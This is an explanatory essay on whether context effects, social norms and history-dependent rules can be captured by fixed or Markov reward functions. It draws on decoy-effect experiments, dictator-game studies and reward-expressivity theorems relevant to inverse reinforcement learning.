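Strictly speaking, the menu never changed in the battery experiment, because the students always had the same two options. A learner that recorded only the available options and the choices would record two conflicting sets of choices from one menu. No utility function defined on that menu could fit both sets, even if each option's utility depended on the whole menu.

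Simonson's students might have had good reasons for choosing either battery, so we can't tell which of them chose wrongly. In 2013 Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues used a task with a right answer, in which participants had to pick the rectangle with the largest area. Height and width took the place of price and quality. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (2025), by Hasan, Liu and colleagues, including Trueblood, says the attraction effect appeared in that task too. If participants were trying to pick the largest rectangle, their goal was the same on every menu, so the shift must have come from how they estimated or compared areas. A context effect is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the chooser's reward depends on the menu.

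### When the effect disappears or reverses

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the attraction effect depends on describing products with numbers. In one experiment, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, worse than the second gamble in both probability and prize. Some participants saw the probabilities as percentages, and others as the shaded part of a wheel. Frederick and colleagues ran a similar experiment with smaller prizes, and another with televisions whose picture quality appeared either as a rating or as a photograph.

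| Experiment | Target's share with numbers, without and with decoy | Target's share with pictures, without and with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles with smaller prizes, 791 people | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

In these studies, the attraction effect was significant in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that added a picture or a verbal description. It was significant in none of the 27 tests where people could taste, touch, see or read about at least one attribute instead of getting a number for it. In a test with soft drinks, adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

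Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce several published effects, including the one with rectangles and a well-known one with magazine subscriptions. In the original subscription study, of 59 MBA students, 43% chose a print-and-web subscription over a cheaper web-only one, and 72% did so when the menu also offered print alone for the same price as print and web together. When Frederick and colleagues gave the same choice to 256 people at a picnic, the shares were 26% without the print-only option and 23% with it.

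Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They tried to produce the effect 91 times, using 73 menus from 23 product classes, and got 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller. In one test, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with a lesser-known cola or lemon-lime drink as the decoy.

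Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year, arguing that a decoy will have little effect on someone who already clearly prefers one of the two main options, and more on someone whose preference is weak (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016). The Boltzmann formula gives the same pattern. If β = 1 and the decoy adds 0.36 to the target's reward, the probability of choosing the target rises from 50% to 59% for someone with no preference, but only from 95% to about 96.5% for someone who already strongly prefers it.

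This reply could explain the soft drink result, since a group that splits evenly between grape and cherry may consist of people who love one and dislike the other, and hardly any of them would switch. It explains the gambles less well, because the odds and prizes were the same in both versions, and it is not obvious why people would have firmer preferences when the odds are shown as a shaded wheel rather than a percentage.

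The effect reversed in other experiments. In 2018 Mikhail Spektor and colleagues found that a decoy could push people away from the option that dominated it when the shapes on the screen were not in a line. Describing options with numbers doesn't guarantee an attraction effect either. Hasan and colleagues recount a 2023 study in which people chose between tasks based on numbers for their length and difficulty, and the decoys had a weak repelling effect however the experimenters laid out the numbers.

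The attraction effect does not always require printed numbers. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments that showed the options as points on a scatterplot. Two gave good evidence of the effect, and one was inconclusive.

### Larger studies and field data

Hasan and colleagues tried to settle how presentation affects the attraction effect with a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data. They varied the order of the options, whether the display used numbers or graphs, and whether it grouped information by option or by attribute. They found a robust attraction effect across these conditions. Its strength depended on the order and on the use of numbers or graphs, but not on the grouping. In contrast, an earlier study had found that grouping information by option made the effect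 vanish.

Results from perceptual tasks are mixed. In *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, Ibarra and Suri (2025) tried to replicate a 2015 experiment in which rhesus monkeys had shown the decoy effect, and they reached the conclusion in their title.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Castillo notes that researchers use "attraction effect" for two effects. The target may gain only relative to the competitor, or its share of all choices may rise, and only the second violates regularity. In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. They found that attraction, compromise and similarity effects reliably changed relative shares, but that attraction and compromise had only weak effects on absolute shares. An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*,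 found that decoys led to violations of IIA whichever brand they targeted, but to violations of regularity only when they targeted the higher-quality brand.

The evidence against the Boltzmann formula is therefore stronger than the evidence against random utility models in general. A learner that allows for varied tastes and similar options could fit some of these shifts in relative share while still assuming fixed rankings. It could not fit increases in the target's absolute share, but the evidence for those is less reliable.

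Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They took prices from the sales records and quality from ratings on Vivino, a wine app. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines, each with a cheaper wine and a better-rated one. Customers favoured a wine over its partner more often when it beat the average of the other wines in the shop on both price and rating. The shift was roughly 1%, and its size depended on how often the customer had bought wine before.

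Nobody assigned the wines to shops at random, so the customers may have differed as well as the menus. Devine and colleagues also had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred each menu from what other people bought in the same shop on the same day. This leaves out any wine that nobody bought. Because they compared only purchases within each pair, their result is evidence against IIA but not against regularity. Still, the reply from Huber, Payne and Puto would predict a small effect if most regular customers already know which wine they like.

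### Is there a stable reward underneath?

In a review, Spektor and two colleagues take context effects as evidence against each option having a fixed hidden utility. On this view, people construct their preferences from the circumstances and the options available. The rectangle task is a reason for caution, because the effect appeared there even though the goal was fixed. Several explanations of context effects still assume that something stable underlies people's choices, but they differ on what it is.

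Hasan and colleagues describe one leading model, which Trueblood and colleagues published in 2014. In this model, a person compares each option with every other option and adds up the results, giving more weight to comparisons between similar options. Suppose a customer values the cheap beer and the good beer equally, and the decoy is worth 1 less than either. With equal weights, the cheap beer and the good beer each gain 1 from the comparison with the decoy, so they remain tied. If the comparison between the cheap beer and the similar decoy counts double, the cheap beer gains 2 and the good beer gains 1, so the customer buys the cheap beer.

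In this example, each beer has the same value on every menu, and only the weights change. A learner could in principle recover those values if it knew how the customer weighted the comparisons. But the weights seem to depend on the display as well as the options, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the original model doesn't predict the display's effect.

An older explanation is that the decoy changes how large a difference looks. Adding a beer with a quality of 40 stretches the range of quality from 20 points to 30, so the good beer's 20-point lead may seem smaller. Huber and colleagues tested this with a more extreme decoy, which should have had a greater effect. The moderate and extreme decoys both raised the target's share by 13 points, so stretching the range cannot be the whole explanation.

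Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify, such as one that beats another option on the menu or is a sensible compromise. To test this, he told some students that their classmates would see and evaluate their choices. Among these students, the $1.90 beer's share was 33 points higher when it dominated the third beer than when its rival did. The difference was 16 points among students whose choices were confidential. The compromise effect was not significantly stronger among students who expected an audience, though it had been in a pilot study.

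If people want to look sensible, a reward over comprehensive outcomes can include that wish, as it can for the guest who avoids the best chair. Context effects are then harder to separate from norms, because choosing what one can defend to others is close to following a social rule. People may do this more when they know someone is observing their choices.

Another possibility is that people use the menu as evidence of how good the options are. Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in 2016 that choices that show context effects can maximise expected value for someone whose estimates of value are noisy. In a simplified version, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a chooser who knows nothing about two options expects each to be worth 1/2. A third option then appears, which the chooser can see is worse than the first but cannot compare with the second. The better of two random draws has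 an expected value of 2/3, so the chooser should now take the first option.

Here the reward stays fixed and the decoy improves the chooser's estimate of it. The effect should then be smaller for people who already know how much they value each option, which agrees with the reply from Huber, Payne and Puto. But the chooser's inference is sound only if the third option is a fair sample. If a shopkeeper or experimenter deliberately added an option worse than the first, the comparison is no evidence that the first is good. A chooser who doesn't realise this will make a mistake, even though the same inference is useful elsewhere.

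Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, developed a broader account of inference from the menu, using Luce and Raiffa's restaurant as their main example. In their version, the diner has learned from experience to assign salmon a desirability of 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the reverse in good ones. If p is the probability that this restaurant is cheap, the desirability of salmon is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) and that of steak is 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p). Frog's legs on the menu lower p, and once p falls below one half, the diner switches to steak. At p = 0.2, for example, steak has a desirability of 0.62 and salmon 0.38.

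In Srivastava and Schrater's example, the numbers 0.7 and 0.3 stay the same for each kind of restaurant and only a belief changes, as with the visitor invited to tea. The example can therefore be explained without abandoning absolute utility, although they conclude that explaining such reversals requires abandoning it.

They extend the account to attraction by assuming that the new menu provides extra evidence in favour of the target. That evidence is harder to identify when a questionnaire already states the price and quality of every beer. The effect still appeared when Simonson printed the full range of each attribute across all brands on the market, which gave students a way other than the menu to judge whether 20 points of quality is a lot.

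Removing the added option would distinguish the visitor from the apple guest. It would also help distinguish these explanations, since only an effect of learning should persist without the decoy. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, students chose with the decoys present and then without them two weeks later. The small difference between the two sessions fits lasting learning, but it fits equally well with students remembering and repeating their earlier answers. Showing people a decoy and removing it before they make any choice would separate these two possibilities.

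## How much do choices shift because of norms?

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money and asks how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say. More than 60% of dictators usually pass something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Economists have often explained these gifts by a stable preference about who ends up with what. When List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, added the single option of taking a dollar from the stranger, the share of dictators who gave anything fell from 71% to 35%, a larger effect than all but a few decoys have.

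### Dictators who may also take

List's participants were students at the University of Maryland. Everyone received $5, and the dictators received another $5, which they could share in steps of 50 cents. Some dictators could only give. A second group could also take $1 from the stranger's $5, and a third could take up to all of it. A final group had the same options as the third, but everyone in it had first earned the money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Each dictator made only one decision.

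| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A negative transfer means that dictators took money on average. With earned money, about two-thirds of them neither gave nor took. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, had already found that adding an option to take money could lead people to take it instead of giving it. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

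It is less obvious that these results break contraction consistency. Suppose someone with a fixed ranking of payoffs gives $1 when taking is not an option. Once taking $1 is also possible, this person may still give $1 or may switch to taking $1. The person cannot switch to giving nothing, because that option was on the old menu and ranked below giving $1.

A drop in giving breaks contraction consistency only if some former givers now neither give nor take. List's averages imply that about 10 of the 46 dictators who could take a dollar did so, and that about 20 (43%) neither gave nor took. When dictators could only give, 7 of 24 (29%) gave nothing. A rise from 29% to 43% would violate regularity, but in samples this small it could easily be due to chance.

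The drop in giving is much firmer evidence against a narrower assumption in the leading models of fairness, that preferences are convex. Here, convexity means that a dictator has a favourite split and likes other splits less the further they are from it. Someone whose favourite is giving $1 should then like taking $1 even less than giving nothing, so adding the option to take should not reduce giving.

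James Cox, John List and colleagues drew the same distinction in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* (2016). They concluded that earlier experiments challenged convexity but were largely consistent with rational choice. In their own more demanding test, with more than 325 dictators, they found that sharing did violate contraction consistency.

### Measuring the norm separately

List suggested that the menu changes the norm. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in a dictator game when taking is impossible, but not when taking is allowed. This explanation could fit almost any result unless somebody measures the norm separately from the behaviour. Krupka and Weber found a way to do that in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013).

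Krupka and Weber asked 199 people to read descriptions of dictator games, without playing them, and rate every available action from "very socially inappropriate" (scored −1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored 1). At the end, the experimenters picked one action at random and paid each rater an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of it matched the most common one in the session. Raters therefore earned the bonus by predicting what others would consider appropriate, regardless of their own views.

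Giving nothing scored −0.75 in the version of List's game without taking and −0.26 in the version where dictators could take $1. The ratings for sharing half hardly differed. To see whether ratings could explain choices, Krupka and Weber used the Boltzmann formula with a reward of

β × (dollars kept) + γ × (appropriateness rating).

For List's data, the estimated weights are β = 1.46 on money and γ = 1.94 on appropriateness. With these weights, raising the appropriateness rating of giving nothing from −0.75 to −0.26 has the same effect as paying the dictator an extra 65 cents to give nothing. It multiplies the odds of giving nothing rather than half by about 2.6. This violates IIA, even though the weights stay the same.

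The option to avoid the game had an equally large effect for a different reason. Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Weber let dictators opt out. A dictator who did so kept $10, and the other person got nothing and never heard about the game. Playing and keeping everything produces the same payoffs, so a dictator who would have shared and cared only about payoffs had no reason to opt out. Yet most dictators did, and average sharing fell by about half.

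Krupka and Weber's raters scored opting out at −0.07 and playing but keeping everything at −0.82. The option to leave hardly affected the ratings of the other actions. A fixed reward over comprehensive outcomes can therefore explain opting out, because keeping the money openly and leaving unnoticed with it are different outcomes. Such a reward can explain List's result only if giving nothing counts as a different option whenever taking is possible.

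### Giving five dollars or not taking them

Krupka and Weber also tested their method on new choices. In their standard game, the dictator started with $10 and the other person with nothing. In their "bully" game, each started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. Both games offered the same 11 final splits, but raters judged the selfish ones more harshly when the dictator had to take money to reach them. For example, leaving the other person with $4 scored 0.14 in the standard game and −0.09 in the bully game.

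These ratings led to two predictions. More dictators should choose the even split in the bully game than in the standard game, because any split that favours them involves taking. Those who do take should more often take everything, because taking $4 is rated almost as badly as taking $5. Keeping $10 instead of $9 lowers the rating by 0.16 in the standard game but by only 0.07 in the bully game.

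A separate group of 106 dictators then played for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% chose the even split in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among dictators who left the other person less than $5, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Krupka and Weber report both differences as statistically significant, but the second compares just 16 of 40 people with 16 of 31. Those counts are too small to be persuasive without their regression, which controls for class size and clusters standard errors by session.

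Raters agreed overwhelmingly that the even split was the most appropriate action, yet most dictators chose something else, so the ratings were not simply predictions of what people would do. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) collected separate ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found that the ratings did not depend on the rater's role. Krupka and Weber also cite work in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country. We would expect this if the ratings reflect the norms of a particular group.

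The ratings for List's games are somewhat weaker evidence than those for the standard and bully games. Each rater saw either the standard or the bully game, but then rated several other versions in a row, including List's. Seeing a version that allowed taking soon after one that didn't may have made the difference more noticeable.

Another explanation for List's result is that people enjoy the act of giving itself, which economists call impure altruism. If not taking a dollar feels like giving one, a dictator who could have taken $1 gets some of that enjoyment without giving anything. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014), in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, tested this by changing how much dictators had to take to reach the same final payoffs. Recipients tended to earn more when dictators had to take more. Dislike of taking therefore seems stronger than enjoyment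 of giving, and treating not taking as equivalent to giving doesn't let a fixed preference explain the result.

### When somebody else's menu changes

A person may also respond to what somebody else could have done. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), the proposer had only two possible offers. One was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the experimenters varied the other.

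| The proposer's other possible offer (proposer, responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| 8–2, so no real choice | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Responders rejected the 8–2 offer about five times as often when the proposer had passed up an even split as when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything. A responder who cared only about payoffs would treat the offer the same way in all four games. Some responders also rejected it when the proposer had no real choice, so unequal payoffs seem to bother some people even when nobody chose them.

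In every row, the responder has the same two options, to accept 2 points or reject them. These choices therefore don't violate contraction consistency, which compares one chooser's choices from different menus. But as with Simonson's batteries, a learner would need to know more than the chooser's own menu. Here it would also need to know what the proposer could have offered.

Responders may be using the proposer's options as evidence of how greedy the proposer is. An 8–2 offer looks greedy if the alternative was 5–5, but fairly considerate if it was 10–0. If responders have a stable wish to punish greedy people, they resemble the visitor who learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine. If they follow a rule against accepting an offer when a fairer one was possible, they are closer to the guest in the apple example. The rejection rates fit both explanations.

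The percentages may not carry over to other versions of the game. Falk and colleagues asked responders to decide in advance how they would answer each possible offer. In a meta-analysis of 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) found that responders are less willing to accept offers when experimenters use this method, and that rejection becomes less common as the amount of money grows. But all four games used the same method and stakes, so neither explains the differences between the rows.

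### Why giving can still look consistent

James Andreoni and John Miller seemed to find the opposite in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). They gave 176 people a series of dictator games, varying the number of tokens and what each token was worth. In one decision, a token might be worth 1 point to the dictator and 3 to the other person, so the dictator could give 3 points by giving up 1. In another, the values might be reversed.

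GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out certain cycles in choice. A dictator who chooses split A when split B is affordable must not choose B when A is affordable with tokens to spare. The same applies to longer chains of choices. Choices that pass this test fit some fixed utility function over the two people's payoffs. Andreoni and Miller found that over 98% of their participants passed or came very close. Only about a quarter were purely selfish, so the consistency did not come from everyone keeping all the money.

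The two sets of results are compatible because the experimenters changed different things. Andreoni and Miller changed the price of giving, but on every menu the dictator could give any amount from nothing to everything and could not take anything that belonged to the other person. If keeping everything was about equally inappropriate on all these menus, a fixed utility could account for the norm's effect. It would fit the giving menus very well but could still fail to predict choices when taking was possible.

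The design may also have helped, because Andreoni and Miller's participants made all their decisions in one sitting and may have tried to be consistent, whereas List compared different people. But a desire to be consistent would not by itself explain why their choices fit a utility function across so many prices.

Cox, List and colleagues proposed a theory that is consistent with both findings. In it, every menu has a moral reference point, which depends on what each person starts with and the least they could end up with. Contraction consistency still applies between menus with the same reference point. If removing options moves the reference point in one person's favour, the theory requires the chosen payoffs to move in that person's favour too or stay the same.

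In List's game, the stranger's minimum payoff is $4 if the dictator may take $1 and $5 if the dictator may only give. Removing the option to take moves the reference point in the stranger's favour, so the theory predicts more giving, as List found. In Andreoni and Miller's games, each person's minimum payoff was always zero, so this part of the reference point never moved.

In this limited form of redescription, the menu affects choice only through a few numbers, so observed choices can disprove the theory. If a dictator gives $1 and the experimenter removes the option of giving $2, the reference point stays the same and the dictator should still give $1. But someone has to make the substantive claim that fairness depends on the worst possible payoffs. A different norm might depend on the average payoff or on whether an even split is possible.

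### Is it the norm or the experiment?

Bardsley favoured the explanation that generosity in dictator games is partly an artefact of the experiment. A participant who is given money and asked how much to give away may conclude that the experimenter wants to see some giving. If the instructions also mention taking, the participant may conclude that taking is acceptable. Participants have reason to look for such hints. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, quote instructions from a bargaining experiment that told people they would do the researchers a favour by maximising their winnings. Falk treats this as a problem for interpreting how they played.

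List's group with earned money is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. These dictators had the same menu as the group that could take up to $5 of unearned money. If people inferred from the menu alone that they should take money, both groups should have taken similar amounts. But only 13 of the 47 dictators with earned money took anything, while the median dictator with unearned money took $4.50. People could still have inferred something from the menu about who was entitled to the money, and earning it could have made that clear regardless of the menu.

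The bully experiment is harder to explain by reputation. Krupka and Weber's dictators moved cash between two envelopes in a hallway and dropped one into a sealed box, so neither the recipients nor the experimenters could tell who had left what. Dictators' choices still differed between the two games. List mentions that self-image could still matter, since a dictator who gives nothing when taking is possible can still think, "I'm not completely selfish."

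Experimenter demand and social norms may be hard to separate even in principle, because guessing what an authority figure considers proper is one way to learn a norm. The distinction still matters for prediction, because dictators who are responding to a researcher should behave differently once no researcher is involved, while those applying a norm they already hold about taking other people's money should behave similarly in other settings where taking is possible.

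### From five dollars to ordinary life

The stakes were small, and the weight people give to norms may depend on the amount of money involved. Krupka and Weber's estimates imply that dictators in their own $10 games would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. In List's $5 game the figure was $2.67. Both are a little over half of the money available, so the amount people will give up to follow a norm may grow with the stakes. Two experiments cannot establish that, but Krupka and Weber also found that weights from the $10 games predicted too much fairness in the $5 games. Neither dollar figure is a reliable guide to what someone would do with $10,000.

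Researchers have also measured norms outside the dictator game. Krupka and Weber describe a study in which Stephen Burks and Krupka used the rating method at a financial firm. Advisers and their supervisors differed over how advisers should treat clients, and mismatches in perceived norms were associated with lower job satisfaction. The study shows that the method can detect norms in a real workplace, but it doesn't test whether those norms change what people choose when their options change.

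List pointed out that people rarely send anonymous cash to strangers in everyday life, although students do it in laboratories around the world. This may be partly because people outside the laboratory can usually walk past, stay uninformed or keep what they have without anyone asking them to share it. When experimenters added one of these options to the dictator game, most dictators used it, so the amount people give without such an option poorly predicts how generous they will be when they have one.

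## Which rules over time can no ordinary reward function express?

A norm can depend on past events as well as on the options available. Someone who has promised to visit a friend should go even if they would now rather stay at home, and a nurse should treat a patient only while the patient consents. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a Markov reward, which can depend on a promise or a refusal only if the current state records it.

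### A robot that must remember consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a robot that looks after a sick person and should give care if and only if the person wants it. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step and whether the person is currently signalling consent, signalling its withdrawal, or doing neither, so there are six possible states. Each signal has a probability of 0.1 per step, so on about 80% of steps the person signals nothing and the robot must rely on the last signal.

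In each of 500 trials, a demonstrator that knew the rule produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard program inferred a reward from these trajectories, and a robot followed the best policy for that reward. In every trial, the robot acted wrongly on 30% to 70% of steps, about as often as if it had tossed a coin. It either gave care without consent or withheld care that the person wanted.

Kasenberg and colleagues explain that the right action depends on the last signal, which the state omits, while the best policy for a Markov reward can depend only on the state. But the state does include the robot's own last action, which can substitute for the last signal. If the robot obeys any signal it receives and otherwise repeats its last action, its policy uses only the six states and follows the rule as long as the robot never makes a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations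 of Markovian Rewards*, give a simple way to construct a Markov reward for this policy, with 0 for the right action in each state and −1 for any other.

The program could not have found this reward, because Kasenberg and colleagues let the reward depend on the state but not on the action. In their simulation, the next state depends on the robot's action and on chance, but not on the current state. The expected future reward from an action is therefore the same in every state, so either one action is best in all six states or both are equally good everywhere. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time, which fits the result. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about missing history than it seems.

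If the robot gives care by mistake after a refusal, its last action no longer reliably shows what the person wants. Without a record of the refusal, it will keep giving care until the next signal, which comes five steps later on average. A robot that had stored the refusal would stop at the next step.

### Adding one bit of memory

Adding the last signal to the state fixes this. It takes one extra bit, which changes to "yes" when the person consents and to "no" when the person withdraws consent, and it raises the number of states from six to eight. Even a reward that ignores the current action then works, such as one that is 1 whenever the robot's last action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. If the bit is "yes" and the robot gives care, the two will match at the next step unless the person withdraws consent first, so the expected reward is 0.9. If the robot withholds care, it is 0.1. The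 robot's actions don't affect later signals, so obeying the last signal is always best, including after a slip.

Kasenberg and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that neither the agent nor its designers will know in advance which part of the history an unknown norm depends on. Knowing this, they write, is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". Storing the whole history does not help, because the agent would then never be in the same state twice. They accept that a program could learn what to remember while it learns the reward. Their own method, which searches for norms written in a formal logic of time, does something similar.

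Their answer is persuasive for norms that nobody has thought of, but less so for consent. Designers of a care robot know that consent matters long before they know exactly what it permits. They can store one bit recording whether consent was given without knowing whether the norm requires care after consent, only allows it, or makes an exception for emergencies. However, storing a bit for every event that might matter quickly increases the number of states. Doing so for 20 events multiplies it by about a million.

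The alternative method also needs some foresight, because someone has to supply the basic facts, such as "consent given", from which it builds a norm. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that the method would take a long time to find the consent norm, and they report testing it on a different task.

Another option is to let utility depend on the whole history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this can express the wish to keep a promise, but it also makes it impossible to rule out absurd explanations from the data. For example, a utility function that assigns 1 to the observed sequence of actions and 0 to every other sequence fits the data perfectly. The same problem arises in one-off choices if the options can be redescribed without limit.

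### What a Markov reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a Markov reward is enough. They start with a person's preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories. They then impose the four standard conditions of expected utility theory:

- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The preferences contain no cycles.
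- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.
- If one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.

These conditions already guarantee a reward of some kind. The reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but calculating that may require remembering everything. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. The utility of a step t followed by a history h must then have the form

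u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. An earlier step can add a fixed amount to the total and make what follows matter less, but it cannot reverse a preference about what follows.

A promise can reverse such a preference. Suppose a person prefers visiting a friend to staying home after promising to visit, but otherwise prefers staying home. By the formula, the visit must have a higher utility than staying home in the first case and a lower one in the second. The apple guest's choices led to the same contradiction, except that the guest's preference depended on the menu and this one depends on the history. Recording the promise in the state removes the contradiction, as redescribing the options did for the guest.

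In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied a different difficulty, which arises when a rule permits several ways of behaving. One of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid. The problem appears even with two squares. Suppose an agent crosses them in turn, going left or right on each, and its first choice doesn't affect where it goes next. Only left-left and right-right obey the rule.

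Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for going left and right on the first square, and l₂ and r₂ the rewards on the second, after any discounting. The two permitted routes are worth (l₁ + l₂) + (r₁ + r₂) in total. The two forbidden routes are worth (l₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + l₂), which is the same total. So no Markov reward can make both permitted routes better than both forbidden ones. A Markov reward could do this if the state included the first choice.

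Abel and colleagues consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a given environment, and constructs one if it can. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no such reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Conventions such as driving on the same side as everyone else permit very different policies, so we might expect them to be hard to express with a Markov reward.

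*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment had such an inexpressible task. That is too strong, because with one state and two actions, a reward exists for every possible set of acceptable policies.

It also matters that the rule permits more than one policy. Skalse and Abate's recipe gives a Markov reward for any single policy that picks one action in each state. So a learner that watches one person who always goes left can fit that person's behavior perfectly. If it also watches someone who always goes right, and fits one reward to both, left and right will look equally good on each square. A Boltzmann-rational agent with this reward would break the rule on half its trips.

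Using more than one reward can help. Suppose reward A deducts 1 for going left on the first square and 1 for going right on the second, and reward B deducts 1 for each of the opposite choices:

| Route | Total of reward A | Total of reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-left | −1 | −1 |
| Right-right | −1 | −1 |
| Left-right | −2 | 0 |
| Right-left | 0 | −2 |

If a route must total at least −1 on both rewards, only the two routes that obey the rule are allowed. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some combination of Markov rewards.

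A similar limit applies to rules about taking turns. Suppose a parent gives a biscuit to one of two children each day and wants the child with fewer biscuits to have as many as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward can express a goal that combines several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can express it too. If the weights on the two children differ, the parent does best by giving every biscuit to the child with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, giving every biscuit to one child is as good as sharing. To take turns, the parent has to remember whose turn it is.

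### Rules about what remains possible

Some rules concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does so. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back.

Suppose a robot may go only to places it can come back from. It may go down a ramp to a cellar, but if someone replaces the ramp with a one-way chute, the same rule forbids going down. An ordinary reward function can express the rule if each case has its own function, with a penalty for the descent in the chute case. But the state (at the top) and the action (go down) are the same in both cases, so no single reward function can express the rule in both.

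Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task in a known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies correctly. However, no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no difference to how it ranks policies. Similarly, Abel and colleagues had found that some of their own tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

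The robot needs to know what its actions can achieve from each place. More memory would not help, because even a perfect record of the past may not show whether there is a way back. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the reward takes an extra input, an estimate of how well the agent could do at a side task, such as returning to the start, from its current state. They leave building and testing the method to future work.

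The norm against taking the last apple may be a modal rule. If its purpose is to keep an apple available, the guest who follows it is protecting other people's options, even if nobody else wants one.

### When the same state offers different actions

If a state always offers the same actions, the state determines the menu, so the reward R(s, a) can depend on the menu too. For example, if the state includes the number of apples, an ordinary Markov reward can penalise only taking the last apple, which fits the guest's choices exactly. A learner can therefore fit a menu-dependent demonstrator without any sign that something is wrong.

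The learned reward fails if the same state later offers different actions. Suppose a café sells small, medium and large slices of cake, and a customer avoids the largest slice on offer so as not to look greedy. The learner's only state is "at the counter", and it fits a reward for each size from data in which the customer chooses medium 90% of the time, small 8% and large 2%. The café then stops selling large slices. The medium slice is now the largest, so the customer usually takes a small one, but the Boltzmann formula predicts a medium slice 92% of the time. Predicting choices from the new menu requires knowing which fact about the menu matters, here whether a slice is the largest.

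### Reward machines

A reward machine explicitly represents the memory that a rule requires. It has a finite set of nodes, one of which is the starting point. Events move the machine from node to node, and the reward for an event depends on the current node. Two nodes, "consent" and "no consent", are enough for the care robot. A signal from the person moves the machine to the matching node, and it stays there until the opposite signal arrives. Giving care earns a reward in the "consent" node and a penalty in the "no consent" node.

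If we treat each pair of an ordinary state and a node as one larger state, the reward is Markov again and standard algorithms work. The memory is still the same single bit, but a person can read and correct the machine. When someone can state the rule in words, a program may be able to build the machine from that description, as in *RM-VLM* (2026).

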